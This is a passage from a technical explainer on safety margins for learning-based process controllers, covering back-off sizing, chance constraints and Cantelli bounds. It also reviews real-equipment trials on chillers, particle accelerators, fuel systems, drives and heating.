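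Thermometers also lag, because their housing takes time to warm. During a steady rise, a typical sensor reads too low by about its response time times the heating rate. With a response time of 30 seconds, the error is 0.25 °C when the contents warm by 0.5 °C per minute and 1 °C at 2 °C per minute. The error is therefore largest when the reaction is accelerating.

Laboratory results can arrive hours after staff take a sample. Until then, the controller has to predict several steps ahead, and the uncertainty builds up. Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026), in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use a formula that, for a single temperature, becomes

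σ²ₕ₊₁ = σ²_f + s²σ²ₕ.

σₕ is the standard deviation of the predicted temperature at step h, σ_f is the model's uncertainty about one step, and s is the change in the next temperature per degree of change in the current one. The table shows the allowance at three standard deviations, assuming that σ_f is 0.4 °C and the last reading was exact.

| Steps since the last reading | Self-correcting process, s = 0.8 | Accelerating process, s = 1.1 |
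|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 °C | 1.2 °C |
| 3 | 1.7 °C | 2.3 °C |
| 6 | 1.9 °C | 3.8 °C |

The allowance soon levels off in the self-correcting process but keeps growing in the accelerating one, so there a faster measurement can be more useful than additional training data.

### Back-off in real-time optimisation

Real-time optimisation repeatedly recalculates the most profitable set-points from current plant data. It faces the same trade-off as a safe learner, since a larger back-off (the margin kept from a limit) prevents violations but reduces profit. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) recommends the smallest back-off that satisfies the limit with the required probability.

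Engineers can set the margin, called a back-off, by simulating many batches with the controller running and increasing the back-off until enough batches stay within the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) describes earlier control methods that do this. The simulation must include the controller because it can correct part of a disturbance during the batch. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of batches stay within the limit, engineers need 299 simulated batches without a violation, and the result applies to real batches only if the simulator is accurate.

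*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) accounts for simulator errors by building the simulator from a Gaussian process. Where the simulator's predictions are uncertain, the method increases the safety margin (the back-off) and reduces the reward, so the controller learns to avoid poorly known conditions. A separate search then adjusts the size of this margin, using one number for each constraint. The researchers tested the method on a simulated bioprocess.

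The limit applies to the whole batch. If each of 24 hourly predictions had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the limit, about 21% of batches would exceed it at least once. Dividing the 1% across the 24 hours (a union bound) keeps the chance for the whole batch below 1%, but raises the margin from 2.3 to 3.3 standard deviations.

A narrow permitted range leaves little room for such margins. Tan and colleagues simulated a polymerisation reactor whose temperature had to stay within 2 °C of its set-point. Their controller started with data from one ordinary batch and updated its model after each new batch. By the eighth update, it produced 17 times as much product as in the first batch, about as much as a controller with a perfect model. Chance constraints made the controller choose safer actions where its model was uncertain. With 95% confidence required for each limit, a standard deviation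 above 1.2 °C in the predicted temperature would leave no permitted temperature.

All these multipliers depend on the shape of the errors. *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Petsagkourakis and colleagues that doesn't assume a normal distribution. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which states that any quantity with a known mean and standard deviation exceeds its mean by at least k standard deviations with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). The resulting back-off is much larger than it would be under a normal distribution.

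| Permitted chance of exceedance | Multiplier for normal errors | Multiplier from Cantelli's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 31.6 |

For the reactor's batch-to-batch variation, the 0.1% allowance would rise from 3.1 to 31.6 °C, which would rule out even the baseline. Engineers can often justify an allowance between these values by collecting data from enough batches to check how often large deviations occur.

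The plant may also not hold the set-point exactly, and robust optimisation accounts for this. Stricker and colleagues cite ARRTOC, a method by Ahmed and colleagues that picks set-points whose neighbours are also acceptable. In simulated case studies, it raised profit by up to 50% compared with ordinary real-time optimisation and substantially reduced violations. If the example reactor's jacket can run 1 °C above a set-point of 130 °C, the peak rises by about 1.6 °C, and the back-off has to include that increase too.

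### Choosing the margin by consequence

The reactor's 8.6 °C is not a general recommendation. Engineers can work out their own value as follows:

1. **Identify the consequence.** Use the plant's hazard analysis to determine what happens at each limit and whether the process would stop there by itself.
2. **Set a tolerable frequency per year.** Divide it by the number of decisions or batches to get the permitted chance for each one, and choose the multiplier for variation accordingly.
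3. **Choose the model multiplier separately.** A model error can affect many batches in a row, so this multiplier should reflect the harm from a whole series of exceedances. The usual constants of 2 or 3 carry no guarantee, as Fiedler and colleagues found.
4. **Add sensor bias, delays and overshoot.** Use the largest values expected before the next calibration.
5. **Test the total where the controller wants to operate.** Increase the back-off if errors there are larger than predicted.

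The table applies the second step to a reactor that runs 730 batches a year, with illustrative frequencies and normally distributed variation.

| Consequence | Tolerable frequency | Permitted chance per batch | Multiplier for variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product outside specification | Ten times a year | 1.4% | 2.2 |
| Alarm that operators can handle | Once a year | 0.14% | 3.0 |
| Automatic trip | Once in ten years | 0.014% | 3.6 |
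| Damage to the vessel | Once in 10,000 years | Too low to claim for the controller | Independent protection needed |

Each multiplier applies at the limit where its consequence begins. The trip is 10 °C above the alarm, so the alarm normally determines the back-off. But if the reaction runs away above the alarm temperature of 180 °C, a batch that passes the alarm will also reach the trip. The controller must then use the trip's multiplier at 180 °C, which increases the initial back-off from 8.6 to 9.1 °C.

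As data accumulate, the controller can reduce the allowance for model uncertainty by itself, but the company must review any change to the 180 °C limit. Under the eCFR's rules on managing change, before the company changes technology or operating procedures, it must consider the technical basis and the effect on safety, and decide who authorises the change.

Staff should also record every excursion above 180 °C, even if it causes no harm. *Know Your Limits*, which describes a programme at the chemical company Celanese, treats such excursions as early warnings of demands on trips and relief valves. If the reactor was expected to exceed 180 °C once a year and does so three times in a month, the back-off is too small or something in the plant has changed. The controller should return to the baseline until engineers find the cause.

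## What has happened when these methods ran on real equipment?

Researchers have run controllers with pessimistic limits on chillers, particle accelerators, a car's fuel system and industrial drives. The chillers had a conventional controller ready to take over and the accelerators had automatic trips, so a wrong bound usually wasted time rather than damaging equipment. None of the trials below involved a chemical reactor, and several related results come from simulators.

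### The commercial cooling trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials that DeepMind and Google ran at two sites with Trane, a provider of building management systems. One site was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The other was a university, where a single chiller plant cooled several buildings. A chiller plant produces cold water for air conditioning, using refrigeration machines, pumps and cooling towers that release the heat outdoors.

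Every five minutes, the controller chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. An ensemble of ten neural networks predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes. It also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements would reach in that time. Let μ_E and σ_E be the mean and standard deviation of the ten energy predictions, and μ_c and σ_c the same for a measurement with upper limit u. The controller then worked as follows:

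1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed constraints on the settings themselves.
2. It kept a combination only if μ_c + ασ_c ≤ u for every constrained measurement, with the signs reversed for lower limits.
3. In 95% of decisions, it ran the combination with the lowest μ_E + ασ_E.
4. In the other 5%, it chose at random, favouring combinations with a low μ_E − ασ_E.

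The constraint test was always pessimistic, but the energy score was optimistic only in the exploratory decisions, about 14 of the 288 made each day. In ordinary decisions, uncertainty counted against an action, because networks trained on logged data can badly overrate unfamiliar actions.

Suppose the supply water must not exceed 7.2 °C and the networks predict 7.0 °C on average. The combination passes if their standard deviation is 0.1 °C and fails if it is 0.3 °C. Now suppose two combinations pass, with predicted power of 500 ± 10 kW and 510 ± 40 kW. An ordinary decision uses the upper ends of these ranges, 510 and 550 kW, so the first combination is chosen. An exploratory decision uses the lower ends, 490 and 470 kW, so the second is preferred.

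Luo and colleagues set α to 1, a practical choice that doesn't give a rigorous bound. Even if the ensemble's spread were accurate and its errors normal, a bound of one standard deviation would be too low 16% of the time. Searching through 100,000 candidates can make this worse by selecting predictions that are too favourable. They could accept the risk because the sites tolerated small violations of these 24 limits.

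Each trial lasted three months, and the new controller alternated daily with Trane's existing rule-based one. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The new controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the existing controller before the trials, so the saving at a typical plant might be larger. The new controller saved the most energy in cool weather and at low loads. On hot days, the equipment ran close to its full capacity, which left less room for improvement.

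Luo and colleagues show constraint results for one trial, in which the new controller met the limits most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. That is reassuring for a cooling system, but it does not mean that violations were rare enough to be acceptable where a limit protects safety.

The building management system checked each of the new controller's actions and could change it before it reached the equipment. The existing controller took over if the new one exceeded a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Staff could also switch the new controller off at any time, and only an operator could switch it back on. The measured violation rate is therefore for the new controller and these safeguards together.

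### Why the cooling trials were difficult

The sites had less than a year of usable records, and the existing controller had kept choosing many of the same settings. The networks could predict those records well without using the settings, so they learned little about what would happen if a setting changed. A reactor with a long record at one set-point would cause the same problem. If all ten networks made the same wrong prediction, the pessimistic test would not detect the error.

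The researchers found the problem by changing one setting in a recorded situation and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers instead of one should use more energy at a load of 700 kW but less at 2,800 kW. They then restricted the networks to 50 of the 176 available measurements and trained them only on data from the new controller, although the existing controller had produced about ten times as much.

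Sensors also drifted. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the thermometer in the main supply pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 45 °F (7.2 °C). The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which delivered water at 45 °F and saved energy. But if a technician had then recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would have delivered water at 47 °F, above the limit. Routine maintenance can therefore make such a learned correction unsafe.

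Some constraints were too tight or contradicted each other. At times no combination of settings satisfied them all. The constraints also sometimes barred the new controller from useful actions that the existing one took. The facility managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely. Trane and the researchers relaxed the constraints case by case. In a reactor, engineers would first have to check whether a limit that seemed too tight was protecting against a real hazard.

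The controller also had to avoid switching a chiller on or off more than once every two hours. Its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the researchers wrote separate rules for how many chillers to run.

Luo and colleagues could not isolate the effect of any one component. Weather, load and equipment kept changing, so a fair comparison would have required running two versions side by side for longer than the trials allowed. The savings of 9% and 13% came from the whole system, including the hand-written rules and the data cleaning. The trials do not show how much the exploratory decisions contributed, or how many violations the pessimistic test prevented.

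### Safe Bayesian optimisation on particle accelerators

Operators often have to retune particle accelerators by trial and error, and a bad setting can send part of the beam into the machine. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) tested safe methods on two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institut in Switzerland. On the High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA), the methods adjusted focusing magnets to reduce beam losses, subject to 224 limits. Breaking any of these can trigger a beam shutdown.

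Their algorithm is a version of LineBO. It samples settings close to the best one found so far, then searches along the line that looks most promising. It normally runs the permitted setting with the highest upper bound on reward. If a setting outside the permitted set looks better, the algorithm instead runs the permitted setting closest to it, provided the constraints there are more uncertain than the reward. This way, it expands the permitted set only in useful directions.

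The researchers used two safety margins. If a signal had a warning level, they used it as the limit instead of the trip level. They also kept the upper bound at least 10% below the limit, so for a part with a warning level of 100 °C, the upper bound could be at most 90 °C.

The table shows the results of the HIPA experiments. Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES are standard search methods with no safety test. The low-current experiment adjusted 5 magnets from a deliberately poor starting point, and the full-current experiment adjusted 16.

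| Method | Low beam current | Full beam current |
|---|---|---|
| Nelder-Mead | Exceeded limits at steps 2–4, trip at step 12 | Not reported |
| Bayesian optimisation without a safety test | Trip at step 19 | Not reported |
| CMA-ES | Exceeded a limit at step 12, no trip | Trip, run ended after 50 steps |
| Safe method, one magnet at a time | No trip | Trip, run ended after 110 steps |
| Safe method, estimated best direction | No trip | Two runs, no trip |

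At low current, the safe methods reduced losses as much as CMA-ES did. At full current, one of three safe runs caused a trip. For the full-current runs, Kirschner and colleagues had used an earlier version that had no 10% margin and combined all 224 limits into one by taking the largest signal relative to its limit. They suspect this made the confidence bounds wrong, although noise in a signal close to its limit could also explain the trip.

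Combining limits can hide a danger. In an invented example, a controller increases a magnet's strength in equal steps, and one signal falls while another rises.

| Magnet setting | Signal A, % of limit | Signal B, % of limit | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 70 | 95 |
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| 2 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 75 | 110 | 110 |

The combined signal falls from 95 to 90% between settings 0 and 1, so a model fitted only to those two measurements may predict a further fall. Signal B rises by 10 percentage points per step, and a separate model of it would capture that rise. For a reactor, separate models of temperature, pressure and cooling load would be safer than one model of whichever is closest to its limit.

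Limiting each step to 10% of the permitted range also saved time, because the other control systems that keep the beam stable need time to settle after a large change. Without the limit, tuning took about 1.5 times as long.

On the other accelerator, the X-ray laser SwissFEL, the researchers maximised the energy of the X-ray pulses while monitoring losses at 16 points. They observed no losses during tuning. The beam apparently never came close to the limit, so this result provides little evidence about whether the bounds would have held near it.

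In all these experiments, the researchers chose the Gaussian process settings by hand. They recommend plotting the predicted safe set so operators can check whether it looks plausible. They warn that no method can guarantee safety if the machine's behavior violates the model's assumptions.

### Fuel pressure and the path between settings

*Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System* (Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues, 2016) presented a method for measuring the fuel system of a petrol engine and tested the method in simulation and on a vehicle. The aim was to learn an accurate model of the system, so the method had no reward to maximise. It measured the setting with the most uncertain outcome among those that passed a safety test on the fuel pressure. The pump had a relief valve, but the researchers wanted it never to open.

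The method estimated the Gaussian process's length scale during the run. An early overestimate could make the permitted set too large, so the researchers capped the length scale at a quarter of each input's range for the first 10 measurements and at half the range until the 20th. For an engine speed range of 5,000 revolutions per minute, the caps would be 1,250 and 2,500. The caps are a rule of thumb without a proof, and they apply during most of the run, since engineers would normally use about 25 measurements for such a system.

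An engine also cannot jump from one speed to another, so the settings it passes through must be safe too. The method returned to a known safe setting after each measurement and checked several points on the way to the next setting. This works if the straight path from the known safe setting to every other safe setting is also safe, which is the star-convexity condition that LC-LUCB requires. The same problem arises in a continuous reactor, because its temperature passes through every value between the old set-point and the new one.

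*Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* replaces such spot checks with provable safety bounds for a whole path and validates them on a real engine example. The bounds describe the Gaussian process's predictions, so they still depend on that model being right.

### Why one drive trial avoided SafeOpt

*Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) tuned the controller of a linear drive, which moves a machine part along a straight track. Before testing on the hardware, the researchers compared SafeOpt with constrained Bayesian optimisation in runs of 50 trials. SafeOpt broke the limits more often when it re-estimated its model settings. The best controller setting was far from the limit, but SafeOpt kept testing near the edge of the safe set to expand it. Fixing the model settings reduced the violations but slowed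 the search.

The researchers therefore used constrained Bayesian optimisation on the real drive, with additional safety measures. Their choice shows that a method with a safety theorem can be riskier than one without if the theorem's assumptions fail.

Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real industrial positioning system accurate to less than a micrometre. They replaced the grid of settings with a series of optimisation problems, which needed a seventh of the computation. The system followed its target path 30% more accurately than with an existing safe learning algorithm, and it also did better than with the manufacturer's automatic tuning.

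### Heating, refrigeration and isotope separation

*Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning* (Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues, 2019) reports a test on a simulated room with real weather data from Zug, Switzerland. The algorithm changed two controller settings once a day during a heating season of about 145 days, and had to keep heating time, temperature overshoot and valve movement within limits.

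The algorithm reduced the median cost by 32% compared with Siemens's fixed settings. This cost combines energy use, heating time, overshoot and valve movement, so the figure is not an energy saving. A version without safety limits reduced it by only 28%, because it tried many poor settings early in the season.

The researchers used β = 2, which is not a rigorous bound. They set each limit so that 97.5% of past values met it, which is more suitable for comfort constraints than for safety constraints. They also tried SafeOpt's rule for expanding the safe set, but it explored for so long that performance was still poor after a whole season. Running the most promising permitted setting worked better, although they acknowledge that this rule can get stuck on other problems.

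The model also included the outdoor temperature, which the controller could measure but not change. Without it, a controller that had learned only at 5 °C might treat the same settings as safe at −5 °C. A reactor controller could similarly include the purity of each delivery of raw material.

The chillers in the cooling trials provide evidence from real refrigeration equipment. *VABO* (2021) proposes a different approach for vapour-compression systems, which most chillers use. These systems can tolerate small, brief violations, so the algorithm explores faster than safe Bayesian optimisation while keeping the total penalty for violations within a fixed budget. A plant could use such a budget for efficiency or comfort limits, but not for a vessel's pressure limit.

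*Efficient Tuning of an Isotope Separation Online System Through Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) simulates a Belgian facility that was not yet operating. The controller adjusts eight voltages to guide a beam of radioactive ions, but its only feedback is whether the beam arrived or hit something on the way. This feedback doesn't show when the beam is getting close to a wall. If every trial so far has succeeded, a model trained on the results may predict that all settings are safe.

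The researchers therefore used a second simulation to estimate how close the beam came to the walls. The table shows the results of 50 runs of 80 trials for this method and for two that learned only from success or failure.

| Source of constraint data | Median violations per run | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure, plus a simulation | 2 | 16% |
| Success or failure only, Laplace approximation | 10 | 2% |
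| Success or failure only, expectation propagation | 11.5 | 4% |

All three methods needed about 25 trials to reach the target, so the extra safety did not slow the search. But even the best method broke a limit in 84% of runs, despite a width multiplier of 5.5, which the researchers had chosen by testing several values in simulation. A bound of 5.5 standard deviations would almost never fail if errors were normal and the model were correct. But here the constraint jumps from safe to unsafe, which violates the smoothness assumption behind the bound.

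### Deployments and studies from 2025 and 2026

*AI-Assisted Transport of Radioactive Ion Beams* (2025) reports that researchers tested and implemented an AI tuning method at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Unlike the Belgian isotope study, this work used a real beamline. It is evidence that automated tuning can work in such a facility, and it suggests that similar facilities could use the method, but it did not test pessimistic safety limits.

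*Data driven drift correction for complex optical systems* uses constrained Bayesian optimisation to keep an X-ray beam in position while its intensity stays at 95% of the starting value. The algorithm multiplies each setting's score by the probability that the setting meets the intensity limit. It can therefore choose a promising setting that might break the limit, which a pessimistic test would exclude. This is reasonable when a violation only dims the beam briefly.

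In bioprocessing, Stricker and colleagues used a simulated cell culture to test a method in which an expert picks the next experiment from a set of options. The expert sees each option's predicted yield, its uncertainty and its probability of meeting the limits. The method did better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation when the expert had perfect knowledge of the process. The researchers say that a lack of trust in automated recommendations still limits practical use.

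Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers or robots on real hardware, so the basic method has a substantial practical record. They also found no standard benchmark problems for the field, so results from different machines are hard to compare. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes the evidence from real deployments of reinforcement learning as narrower than the rest of the literature and notes that success still depends on accurate simulators.
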